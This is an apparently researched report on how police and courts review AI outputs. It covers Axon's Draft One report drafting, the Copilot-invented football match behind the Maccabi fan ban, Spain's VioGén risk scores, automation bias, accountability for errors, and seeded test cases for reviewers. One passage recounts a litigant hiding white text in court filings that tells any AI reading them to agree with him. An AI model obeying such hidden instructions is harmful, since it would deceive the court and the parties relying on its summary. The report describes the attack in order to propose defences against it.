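| 40 | 55% | 21% |
| 100 | 87% | 45% |

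Many of these mistakes would be trivial, such as a wrong house number. But while an examiner can at least see that a photograph is blurred and know to be careful, a language model writes false details in the same confident prose as true ones.

Omissions are even harder to notice. If a suspect asked for a lawyer and the draft leaves this out, nothing in the text shows that the request is missing. A reviewer who only reads the draft can spot contradictions and clumsy wording, but cannot tell whether the account is true or complete.

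The reviewer needs the source, such as a recording, an officer's notes or a database entry, and a link from each statement to the relevant part of it. If the draft says a driver admitted to drinking two beers, the link should open the recording at the few seconds in which he says so. Checking 40 statements at 20 seconds each takes about 13 minutes, while replaying a half-hour recording takes 30. Links do not reveal omissions, though, because an event left out of the draft has no statement to link from. To find omissions, someone has to go through the recording or compare the draft with a previously prepared list of the main events.

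*Arbuckle v Tanner*, a court case Hopkins describes in *If your AI risk register says ‘human review’, send it back*, shows the value of checking a document against outside sources. AI-generated court transcripts carried the name, registration number and signature of a real transcriber who had not produced them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies, and contacted the transcriber. Rereading the AI-generated transcripts would probably not have exposed the problem, because they looked genuine.

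### From body camera to signed report

Draft One, from the American body-camera maker Axon, is among the best-documented tools for drafting police reports. It works roughly as follows:

1. The officer stops recording. The camera's audio uploads automatically and software transcribes it.
2. Five minutes later, according to Axon, the officer can generate a draft. A language model summarises the transcript. It does not use the video, so if nobody mentions a knife aloud, the draft has no basis for including it.
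3. The draft contains blanks for details that the officer must add. Axon describes filling them in as compulsory before the officer can copy or submit the text, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found that officers could simply delete them.
4. The officer corrects the draft. Axon lets officers view the transcript beside the recording while they do this.
5. The officer signs an acknowledgement that they have reviewed the text and that it fits their recollection.
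6. The officer copies the text into the force's records system or, in Axon's own system, submits the report to a supervisor.

By default the tool covers only minor incidents and charges, but each force can change that. Officers can also generate one draft from several colleagues' recordings. This may give a fuller account, but the officer who signs it could be vouching for a conversation they never heard.

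Guariglia and Maass (2025) investigated Draft One for EFF in *Axon's Draft One Is Designed to Defy Transparency*. In the version they investigated, the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window, so nobody could later tell which words came from the software and which from the officer. If an officer generated several drafts from the same audio, EFF found no way to check whether the software had interpreted it differently each time.

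Axon replied, as quoted in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, that police have long saved only the final, approved report. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but an officer who writes alone discards only their own sentences. An AI draft is the only record of what the officer had to check, and without it nobody can count the errors the officer corrected or missed.

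Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) lists a retention report for original AI-generated drafts, so police forces can apparently now keep them.

### The officer as a witness

An officer who reviews a report on a scene they attended is also a witness, and reading the draft first can make them a less reliable one. In experiments that the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus began in the 1970s, people who read a misleading account of an event often later reported details from the account as things they had seen. The pilots who "remembered" cues that had never appeared made a similar mistake.

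Suppose an officer saw a man reach for his jacket pocket, while a colleague shouted that he was going for his waistband. The AI draft uses the word "waistband" because it is on the audio. The officer reads the draft, finds it plausible and signs it. Months later, the officer testifies that the man reached for his waistband. The recording, the report and the testimony now seem to agree, but all three come from the colleague's shout.

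This also weakens the acknowledgement in step 5, because the officer compares the draft with a memory that the draft may already have altered. How often this happens with AI drafts is uncertain, and it may be rare for striking details that the officer remembers well.

Memory can be wrong too, and a recording will often be more accurate about what people said. But a court may also need to know what the officer saw and believed before using force or searching someone, and audio contains little evidence of that.

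The simplest safeguard is for the officer to write or dictate a short account before opening the AI draft, and for the force to keep that account. The officer can then use the recording to add exact words and correct the order of events, marking any point on which they changed their mind. The account also helps catch omissions, because anything in it that is missing from the draft is easy to see. Writing the account takes a few minutes, which is a real drawback because forces buy these products to save time.

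### Time saved and errors caught

The main argument for drafting tools is that officers spend too long at their desks. *Axon Draft One*, a product description on the trade website Officer.com, says US officers spend up to 15 hours a week, or 40% of their working time, on what amounts to data entry. It also reports that prosecutors and defence lawyers welcome the drafts' better quality. If officers really got several of those hours back, they could patrol more or investigate more cases.

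The best test of that promise is *No Man's Hand* (2024), a randomised trial by Ian Adams and colleagues with 85 patrol officers in a medium-sized American police department. Across 755 reports, AI assistance made no significant difference to how long officers spent writing. The trial covered one department and an early product, and newer software may do better. JUSTICE also concluded in its 2025 report that AI for summarising and drafting had not brought efficiencies.

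One possible reason is that the work moves from writing to checking. Hopkins gives the example of a tool that saves ten minutes of drafting but requires fifteen minutes of checking by an experienced colleague. This gives police forces an incentive to check less, because that is the easiest way to make the tool save time. A force that reports a large time saving should also report how long officers spent reviewing the recording.

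There is much less evidence on errors. Guariglia and Maass found little beyond anecdotes, as one would expect if the original drafts had disappeared. Even with the drafts, a count of corrections, like an override rate, would not show whether the officer changed the right things.

Prosecutors have particular reason to worry about rare but serious errors, because even one can cast doubt on an officer's evidence. JUSTICE reports that some prosecutors in the United States refuse to work with AI-drafted witness statements because of problems such as a draft that placed an absent officer at the scene. If a defence lawyer finds an error like that in a signed statement, they can fairly ask whether the officer read the rest. It could also weaken other cases that depend on the same officer's word.

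Mistakes can also occur before drafting starts. JUSTICE mentions transcription software that invented racial identities for speakers. If a transcript contains an error like this, or drops the word "not", a faithful summary will repeat it. Participants in the workshop run by Jorgensen and colleagues seem to have recognised this danger. The three groups that rated AI summaries and analysis of reports put them at low or medium risk, while the five that rated transcription and translation of calls, statements and interviews gave ratings from low risk to unacceptable.

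### What Utah and California require

Two American states passed laws on AI-written police reports in 2025. Utah's S.B. 180 requires a disclaimer on any report written wholly or partly with generative AI and requires the officer to certify that they checked the report for accuracy.

California goes further with SB 524. Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* reports that the governor signed it on 10 October 2025. Each page of a report must disclose the use of AI. The law's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 524*, requires the report to name every AI program used and to state prominently: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true.

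The force must also keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with an audit trail that identifies who used the AI. According to the California Senate press release on the bill, the records also identify the video or audio behind the report. A defence lawyer can then check the officer's review by comparing the source, the AI's draft and the signed report.

According to the summary in CalMatters' *SB 524*, a draft does not count as the officer's own statement. This seems sensible, because otherwise a lawyer could present the software's mistake as the officer's earlier claim, and officers who corrected their drafts carefully would look inconsistent.

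However, the disclosure does not show which sentences came from AI, and an officer can sign the verification without opening the recording. The California Legislature analysis defines the first draft as the initial document produced solely by AI. If an officer generates three drafts and edits the third, the first may be a poor guide to what the officer reviewed. An early version of the bill, summarised by LegiPlex, would have required forces to keep every draft. That would have been better for checking the officer's review, and storing text costs very little.

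Neither law requires officers to record their own recollection first. Both concern reports written with AI, so they might not apply when someone types one false claim from an AI search into an otherwise ordinary document, as happened in the best-known British error.

### The football match that never took place

On 16 October 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham followed a recommendation from West Midlands Police and decided that Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters should not attend their club's match at Aston Villa on 6 November. Such groups bring together local bodies to advise the council on crowd safety. After heavy public criticism, the group met again on 24 October to reconsider, and its chair asked the police for a written report on their intelligence. In the report, the police cited a match against West Ham United on 9 November 2023 as Maccabi's most recent in the UK, but that match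 never took place.

The error was seven weeks old by then. Guildford (2026), the chief constable at the time, described how it spread in a letter to Parliament's Home Affairs Committee. British police split the command of large operations into gold (strategy), silver (planning) and bronze (specific tasks). On 5 September, the force's intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, to research when Maccabi had last played in the UK, and emailed the result to the silver commander, who noted it in the operation's plan. The intelligence manager reported it to the first gold meeting on 17 September, and in October it went into the report for the safety group.

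Anyone on this route could have caught the mistake by looking up a fixture list. The intelligence manager was the one who knew where the answer came from, and so was best placed to check it. The force's football officer had also run a Google search on the same subject, so comparing the two results might have exposed the error. The silver commander had seven weeks to check it, and the people at the gold meeting could have asked for a source.

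In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026), then the chief inspector of constabulary, found that some material in the force's report had never passed through its dedicated intelligence structure. The bronze commander for intelligence had no part in preparing the report, but someone at the most senior level of the force approved it anyway. The people responsible for validating intelligence therefore had no chance to catch the error, and the person who approved the report had a finished document that looked as if others had already checked it.

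The claim's origin had also become hard to see, because in an email, a plan and then a briefing it looked like a fact that a colleague had established. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) cites evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that senior officers did not initially know about it. Guildford told MPs on 1 December that the error came from "social media scraping", and on 6 January that it came from Google and that the force did not use AI. He learned about Copilot on 9 January. If the first email had been required to include a link to a match report, the recipient could have found out within a minute that the link was missing, dead or irrelevant.

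### How much of the report was wrong

By itself, the invented match was a small detail. Guildford told MPs in December that it was one wrong assertion in a document of eight or nine pages and that the force stood by the main points, as The JC's *West Midlands Police accused of using AI in report justifying Maccabi ban* recounts. But Cooke went on to list eight inaccuracies. Several of the others concerned disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in November 2024, which had been central to the recommendation:

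| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200 |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group |
| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official reports recorded one alleged assault on one driver |
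| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

The claim about the river reversed the victim and the attackers. The force already had official Dutch reports with the correct version, so a reviewer who traced the sentence to its source would have found the mistake.

It is unclear how many of these claims came from Copilot. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam came from it, but the committee's report does not always distinguish these from human errors. Guildford called the figure of 5,000 officers a "professional assumption". Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers in connection with a different match, in Paris. A rule requiring a source for each claim might have prevented that kind of mistake, but a ban on AI would not have.

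The force also had no original record of a video meeting with Dutch police on 1 October. An officer took handwritten notes, turned them into an email eight days later, and did not keep the notes. Nobody had recorded the meeting. When the Dutch police disputed the British account, the inspectors could not establish exactly what each side had said.

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessment. This is close to selective agreement, since claims that made the visiting fans look dangerous fitted what the planners already expected. The safety group did not correct for this bias, and the committee criticised its members for not challenging the police, given that the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record. *The Sunday Times* eventually asked the Dutch police about the claims, which the reviewers had not done.

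It is unclear whether the AI errors caused the ban. The invented match appeared in the written report only after the original decision, and Cooke found no material inaccuracy in the silver commander's first oral briefing. However, the gold commander sent the group's chair a letter on 10 October, six days before the decision, and the committee traces some of the letter's questionable claims to an AI search. The planners had also known about the supposed West Ham match since September. The force also had real intelligence about protests and threats to the visiting fans, so the group might have reached the same decision with an accurate report.

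The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, is investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. The IOPC (2026) says one allegation is that the staff member found inaccurate information through AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The watchdog had made no findings by its August 2026 update.

Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026) reported that the new leadership had turned Copilot off and that it was still off in March 2026. That makes sense as a temporary measure, but the original search was already unauthorised, and staff can reach similar tools on any phone. The problem may also extend beyond one force. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) covers an investigation into a senior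 Derbyshire officer for allegedly using Copilot in criminal cases. Staff who can admit to using AI without being punished are more likely to label the result, which makes it easier for the next person to check.

### Approving one text and filing another

Even a perfect review does not help if someone later files the wrong version. In *JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes*, another of Hopkins's cases, a Florida lawyer told an appeal court that he had found and removed invented legal authorities from an AI draft, but the court had received the uncorrected version.

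The version of a police report that someone checks may differ from the one that others use. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* describes officers copying the finished text into a separate records system. An officer might paste an older version, or a supervisor might approve the report before the officer generates part of it again. If someone summarised the case for a prosecutor from the first version, the summary will still contain any errors the officer later corrected in the report.

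Hopkins recommends tying each approval to a specific version, so that any later change is visible. A records system can do this by locking the approved text or by storing a hash, a short code calculated from the text that changes if even one character does. If the hash has changed when someone files the report, the system should send the report back to the reviewer. Each summary should also carry the version number of the report it summarizes, so that correcting the report flags the summary for another check.

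The reviewer and the software must also work from the same text. In *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, which Hopkins also discusses, a man representing himself hid tiny white text in his court filings that told any AI system reading them to agree with him. The trick failed because the court did not use AI on the filings. A police force that uses AI to summarise files from suspects or complainants could be more exposed, because an officer reading the page would see only the visible words. Before the summary is made, software can extract all the text in a file, including anything hidden, and show it to the officer.

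## Authority to disagree, and who answers for errors

An officer who finds a mistake in a match, a score or a draft still has to act on it. Officers usually have the formal power to reject an output, but they may not feel free to use it. A supervisor may demand an explanation, colleagues may get extra work, and an officer who turns out to be wrong is on record as having made the decision. As Ji (2026) notes in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, a person can keep responsibility for the final decision while a system changes where that person's attention and confidence go.

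### Why agreeing is safer

Suppose a tool like Durham's HART rates a man as high risk, and an officer must decide whether to charge him or offer him a rehabilitation programme.

| Officer's decision | If the man is dangerous | If the man is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the score and charges him | The decision looks right | Probably nobody discovers the mistake |
| Overrides the score and offers the programme | The officer takes the blame | Probably nobody notices that the officer was right |

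When an officer wrongly overrides the score, the man may commit a new crime, and the officer's name will be on the file. Wrongly following the score creates no such record, because nobody learns how the man would have behaved on the programme. If someone does complain, the officer can cite the score.

A little algebra shows how strongly this can discourage disagreement. Let *q* be the probability that the score is right, *B* the blame for wrongly overriding it and *b* the blame for wrongly following it. An officer who cares only about avoiding blame compares *qB* with (1 − *q*)*b*, and overrides the score only if

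*q* < *b* / (*b* + *B*).

If the blame for wrongly overriding the score (*B*) equals the blame for wrongly following it (*b*), the officer overrides whenever the score is more likely wrong than right. If *B* is nine times *b*, the officer overrides only when more than 90% sure that the score is wrong. Some extra caution is reasonable when one mistake does much more harm than the other, but the blame should then depend on the harm, not on whether the officer agreed with the computer.

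### How VioGén scores a case

Spain has used a risk score for domestic violence nationwide since 2007. The Interior Ministry's system, VioGén, estimates how likely a woman who has reported a partner or former partner is to suffer violence again. Police had made more than 7.1 million assessments with it by January 2025, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025).

*An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation that The Star republished, describes how police use software to assess a woman's risk. An officer interviews the woman, reviews documents, speaks to witnesses and answers 35 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the man used a weapon. The software adds up the answers using fixed weights. Signs of jealousy or suicidal tendencies in the man, for example, count for more than some other answers. The total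 places the woman at one of five levels, from negligible to extreme risk.

A woman's risk level largely determined her protection. Women at the lower levels mainly got follow-up calls, while those at the higher levels got patrols near their homes and, in extreme cases, round-the-clock surveillance. Officers also send the score to the prosecutors and judges handling the case, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

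Officers can raise the risk level that the software assigns but cannot lower it. The official *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020) describes the assessment as an aid to the professional's decision. In practice, officers accepted the level about 95% of the time, but that figure alone cannot show whether they checked it.

Fear of blame only partly explains why officers agree with the score so often. An officer who raises a score is unlikely to be criticised for underestimating the danger, so an officer who only wanted to avoid blame would raise scores often. But raising a score immediately creates work. A commander in Seville told the Times that about 20 new cases arrived every day, and a police union said some officers were each responsible for more than 100 women. If an officer raises a score and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the patrols prevented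 one or were unnecessary. Officers may also trust the score, or believe that following it will be a good enough defence.

More discretion would not necessarily improve matters. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country*, the Basque police use a different tool that leaves a lot of room for officers' personal opinions, and its accuracy is unclear.

### Deaths after low scores

In January 2022, Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her at low risk, and the police accepted the rating. Seven weeks later, her husband killed her. Her neighbours, who had heard her screams, told the Times that police never interviewed them. A police report noted that Hemid was tired and wanted to end her interview. The score therefore rested on incomplete answers, and the officer was better placed than the software to detect that.

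The low score also seems to have affected what happened next. Hemid won a restraining order, which her husband largely ignored. When her brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help, he was told the police would do nothing because the score was low.

The judge in Stefany González Escarraman's case also relied on the score, using the police assessment as evidence when the judge could have corrected it. In 2016, her husband punched and choked her, and VioGén rated her risk as negligible. She went to court the next day with a swollen black eye. The judge refused a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record, and her husband killed her about a month later.

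Eva Jaular's former boyfriend killed her and their baby daughter in 2021, after VioGén rated her at low risk. Six weeks earlier, according to a police report, he had stabbed a knife into the sofa cushion beside her and remarked on how well it stuck. A yes-or-no question about weapons can leave out such details, and this one might have led an officer to raise her risk level.

By 2024, current or former partners had killed 247 women whom police had assessed with VioGén. The Times found scores for 98 women in reports by a judicial agency, and 55 of those scores (56%) were negligible or low. The Interior Ministry objected that some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or were committed by a different partner.

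The scores still have some value despite these deaths. About 83% of active cases in 2024 were at the two lowest levels, compared with 56% of the 98 women. If that 83% was typical of earlier years, women with higher scores were almost four times as likely to be killed, despite getting more protection. The ministry also says that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007, though other changes may have contributed. Still, more than half of the 98 women were at the levels with the least protection, where an officer's power to raise a score matters most.

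### What changed in 2025 and 2026

A new version, VioGén 2, and a new police protocol took effect on 30 June 2025. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the software can no longer label a woman as facing no risk and that officers must enter more information. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) explains that some victims' organisations had objected even to low ratings, because an abuser may see a report to the police as a challenge. The protocol also adds alerts to judges and prosecutors about cases that could become more violent or lethal.

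Better information should improve the scores. But removing the lowest label would not have helped Hemid or Jaular, who were scored one level above it. The alerts give another person a reason to look at a dangerous case, but that person will add little if they rely on the same incomplete answers.

The argument about low scores has continued. *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos* (López Quiroga, 2026) reports that the Madrid regional government asked for an urgent review in October 2026 because only 1% of active cases were rated high or extreme risk. That percentage doesn't show whether the scores are too low unless we also know roughly how many women are in serious danger. A senior prosecutor called VioGén 2 a "good" tool the same month, but *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* (Bolaños, 2026) reports that the separate units that assess victims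 are overloaded or do not exist yet.

The Interior Ministry is preparing another protocol, with new risk factors drawn from dozens of killings and attempted killings. The next government will have to launch it, according to Borraz (2026), in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*. A better score can help only women whom the police know about. Partners or former partners killed 47 women in 2026 up to late November, and in 34 of those cases there was no earlier report on record against the killer, according to AIthropology Lab's *Who bears the burden of proof* (2026).

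### Judges and risk scores

American judges seem to disagree with risk scores more often than Spanish police do. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on these scores in criminal courts. The strongest evidence comes from a randomised field trial of the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine factors to predict how defendants will behave before trial. The trial covered 1,891 cases, and judges received the assessment in some of them. When they had it, they followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Their rates of wrongly lenient and wrongly harsh decisions did not differ significantly with or without it.

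Judges could behave in very different ways and still produce this null result. Suppose they get 700 of 1,000 decisions right without help, and that a score is also right 70% of the time, with independent mistakes. Judges who ignore the score still get 700 right. Judges who always accept it correct 210 of their 300 mistakes but get 210 of their 700 correct decisions wrong, which also leaves 700 right. Judges who study the score carefully may also get 700 right if it adds no new information.

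In the real trial, judges accepted 70% of the recommendations and rejected the rest. They may have deferred to the score in some cases and ignored it in others. The 70% does not measure the score's influence, because judges would have made many of the same decisions without seeing it. If the two groups were about the same size, the trial's margin of error was roughly four percentage points, so it could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

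Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance, citing research from Virginia in which the influence of risk scores on sentencing fell over time. This is a fair reading of the average, but individual judges differ. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also discuss research by Victoria Angelova and colleagues in which the freedom to disagree with the algorithm helped only some judges. Those judges made better decisions than the algorithm, apparently because they noticed relevant facts that it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Less successful judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an address was a poor guide to who would misbehave.

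The 70% and 95% figures are not directly comparable because the tools and decisions differ. Judges are also more independent than police officers, hear from both sides, and can depart from a score in either direction. Even so, a judge may still not question a score, as Escarraman's case shows.

### Accountability for what?

Forces could try to counter reviewers' temptation to agree by making them answer for their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using a flight simulator task like the one in their earlier research. They made some students accountable for their overall performance, and others for the accuracy of their decisions, their response times or how well they followed a moving target.

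Students who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer unannounced events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Accountability for speed or for following the target did not have this benefit. A force that judges reviewers by how quickly they clear alerts should therefore not expect this to help them catch more mistakes.

Process accountability means having to justify how one reached a decision, whatever the result. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three experiments, none of which involved automation. Process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability in fairly simple tasks, but not in complex ones where the meaning of one fact depended on others.

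| Reviewers must answer for | Effect on errors |
|---|---|
| Accuracy or overall performance | Fewer automation errors among students |
| Speed | No similar reduction |
| The process of deciding | Better judgement in simple tasks, but not in complex ones |
| Agreement with the system | Not tested in these experiments, but likely to increase commission errors |

Process accountability might work well for a rule such as "check the alibi before seeking a warrant". It may work less well for a domestic violence assessment, where an unemployed man with a knife can be more dangerous than either fact alone would suggest.

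The benefit may also be smaller for professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the researchers had made them so, checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

Accountability usually works best when people know before deciding that they will be held accountable but do not know what their audience thinks, according to a summary of earlier research in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019), an Arizona State University thesis. People who know their audience's views tend to tailor their answers to them, as Tetlock (1985) argued in *Accountability*. A sergeant who openly expects officers to follow the score will therefore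 probably get more agreement rather than more careful decisions.

### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the nearest person can take the blame despite having had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas blaming the nearest person protects the system's reputation and the organisations behind it.

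An officer might have to review 200 alerts in a shift without access to the original images. If a wrong alert leads to an arrest, the force can blame "human error" and say it has retrained the officer. That may be true, but the next officer will have the same workload and still no access to the images. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher, made a similar complaint about VioGén, telling the Times that the system gets the credit for successes while people get the blame for failures.

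Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that decision-support systems can erode their users' sense of responsibility. An officer can therefore feel that the computer has made the decision, and so check it less, and discover only afterwards that everyone else considers the decision the officer's.

Organisations can also escape blame when each points to another's part in a mistake. In a Stanford Law Review essay, *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, Vagle discusses the arrest of Angela Lipps, the Tennessee woman whom police wrongly linked to bank fraud in North Dakota. The software's maker said that trained officers had to corroborate its results independently. Police admitted "a few errors", including relying on a partner agency's AI tools.

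### Dividing responsibility

Each party should answer for what it could control. The division below is a proposal, not a summary of any country's law.

| Party | Controls | Should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Officer | What to check, record and tell a court | Skipping a feasible check, or ignoring or hiding contrary evidence |
| Supervisor | Workload and the response to objections | Ordering action on an unchecked output, or punishing a well-founded override |
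| Police force | Choice of system, staffing, training and rules | Errors that result from its normal practice |
| Vendor | Design, testing and instructions | Known defects it did not disclose, or accuracy claims it cannot support |

Several parties can be responsible for the same error. If an officer hides an alibi and the force has no rule requiring disclosure, both are at fault. In Spain, the Interior Ministry designed the score and set the rules for using it, so it cannot blame an outside vendor for either. In 2020, Escarraman's family won a verdict against the state for failing to adequately assess her risk and protect her.

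American courts are dealing with the same division case by case. The claim in *Osorio v. Kilmer* is against an individual detective, while Killinger's case against Reno depends on whether the city failed to train its officers.

### Would more liability make officers defensive?

Making officers personally liable for more errors could backfire. An officer who fears a lawsuit may choose the decision that is easiest to defend, and that will often mean following the system. Officers could also become too cautious. About 15,600 of the 92,000 women with active VioGén cases in 2024 were at medium risk or above. If officers raised one in five of the lower scores to medium, the number of women at medium risk or above would almost double to about 30,900. Without more staff, the women in most danger would probably get less protection.

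The effect of liability depends on which mistake is penalized. Officers who are liable for arresting innocent people have a reason to look for corroboration, and the main drawback is that some guilty people stay free for longer. If officers are liable for failing to prevent a killing, they have a reason to rate everyone as high risk. *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) distinguishes following rules too closely from straying too far from them. A force that punishes only one of these errors should expect more of the other.

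Removing personal liability altogether would be worse, since neither poor training nor badly designed software can excuse an officer who conceals an alibi from a judge. For honest mistakes, a force could promise not to discipline officers who checked the available evidence and recorded their reasons at the time. This protection should apply whether officers agree with the system or override it. Otherwise, it would give them a new reason to prefer one answer.

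Supervisors also need to avoid judging a decision by its outcome alone. Fewer than one in 3,000 women assessed by VioGén were later killed, so even excellent assessments will sometimes precede a death. To judge fairly, supervisors need to ask whether the officer missed or ignored something available at the time, such as the neighbours who heard Hemid scream.

### Reasons, disclosure and outside supervision

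Recording reasons makes that question easier to answer, but only if officers also give reasons for agreeing. Otherwise a supervisor has nothing to examine when an officer accepts a score. VioGén's 7.1 million assessments over about 17 and a half years average around 1,100 a day. Writing a one-minute note on each would take roughly 19 hours of police time a day nationwide, less than three officers' shifts.

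Officers could still paste in the same sentence every time. A useful form would require specifics, such as one fact the software did not consider and what the officer could not check. A judge would have learned more about Hemid's case from "The victim was exhausted, and we have not spoken to the neighbours" than from "low risk".

The same notes should go to the court with the score, so that the judge does not mistake an incomplete assessment for a thorough one. A defendant whose liberty depends on a score should be able to see and challenge the answers behind it. In domestic violence cases, disclosing some of those answers could endanger the woman, so a judge may need to withhold them from the defendant or let only his lawyer see them.

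Women who report violence need this information too. The Times found that the victims it interviewed rarely knew about the algorithm's role. One of them, Luz, repeatedly received low scores because fear and shame kept her from telling police everything. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her score rose to extreme and she received round-the-clock protection. Officers could let every woman check her answers before submitting the form, although some would still be too afraid to correct them.

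Supervision from outside the force can reveal problems that officers and their managers have reason to overlook. When the Times investigated VioGén, the Spanish government had refused to allow an outside audit of the algorithm. The judicial reports on killings gave some outside scrutiny, but only after women had died.

West Midlands Police and the region's elected police commissioner set up a data ethics committee in 2019 to get outside advice earlier. The committee was the first of its kind in British policing and includes academics and members of the public. It meets every three months to discuss the force's data projects and publishes most of its documents. Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*, conclude from 26 interviews and the committee's records that such a body can improve police AI if it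 has a clear role, proper support and genuine community representation.

But the committee has no budget or powers of its own, and the chief constable or the commissioner decides whether a project goes ahead. It examines projects that others bring to it, so it would not normally hear about an employee's unauthorised search, such as the one that produced the imaginary West Ham match. An outside supervisor could do more if it had a legal right to inspect records uninvited and the power to suspend a system until the force fixes it.

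## Measuring review, and the case against relying on it

An outside supervisor will probably learn from a force's records how many outputs its reviewers rejected. To judge whether the review works, the supervisor also needs the catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that reviewers rejected) and the false rejection rate (the share of correct outputs that they rejected).

Nobody can calculate either without knowing which outputs were wrong, and ordinary police work seldom reveals this. When a reviewer rejects a match, the investigation usually moves on, and nobody learns whether the person in the photograph was the offender. Nobody discovers that a reviewer accepted a wrong match unless someone disproves the match, as Angela Lipps did with her bank records.

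This can make very poor review look excellent. The random reviewer described earlier rejected 100 matches, of which only 10 were wrong, and let 90 other wrong matches through. If the force assumes that every rejection was correct and hears about only nine of those 90, it will calculate a catch rate of 100 ÷ 109, or 92%, when the true rate is 10 ÷ 100, or 10%.

### Planting errors with known answers

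Many airports get around this problem by having X-ray machines occasionally project a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the picture of a real passenger's bag. The machine records whether the screener notices the item, then shows the screener the correct answer. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that EU rules lead many airports to retrain screeners who score below a minimum and to make them pass a test before they return to work. At the airport the researchers studied, screeners found 88% of the planted items.

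A police force could do something similar with seeded test cases, which have known answers and are mixed in with real work. For example, it could film staff volunteers on CCTV and search for them in a custody database that does not contain their photographs. Any match the software returned would then be wrong, and often convincing. Adding some of the volunteers' photographs to the database would produce right matches too. The wrong candidates would be real people, so someone outside the review team would have to stop each test case before an investigator acted on it.

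The results depend on how realistic the cases are. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of the airport's planted images and judged that 34% looked artificial in some specific way or showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) reported a later experiment with 83 screeners in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*. They estimated that removing the visual flaws would lower the detection rate by only about one percentage point. Leaving out the simplest bags lowered it by about 10 points. A police force that tests its reviewers with obvious mismatches would overrate them in the same way.

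Seeding errors also changes how reviewers behave. If a reviewer handles 1,000 real matches, 10 of them wrong, and the force adds 81 wrong ones, the share of wrong matches rises from 1% to 8.4%. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 who tries to get as many answers right as possible would then catch about 42% of wrong matches instead of 10%. This is a good reason to seed errors all year. A force that tests for only one month a year cannot assume that the score applies to the other eleven.

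Reviewers may also behave differently if they recognise the tests, and the tests are hard to keep secret. *Aviation Security*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), describes a separate programme in which airport staff sent people through checkpoints with prohibited items. When a contractor ran the same kind of test at 40 airports, screeners did worse than in the local tests. Officials at seven of the 10 airports that GAO contacted had trouble finding testers whom the screeners would not recognise. The national figures for planted images were also incomplete in 2013, because nearly 14% of airports reported no results.

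Crime laboratories have the same difficulty. Gardner, Neuman and Kelley (2021), in *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing*, note that analysts who know they are taking a test may not behave as they do in routine work. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) announced that analysts in five of its sections could no longer tell tests from real cases. According to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, the laboratory did this without a substantial budget increase. Case managers pass requests to the analysts, so a test can arrive like any other case. Smaller laboratories without a dedicated quality team would find this harder.

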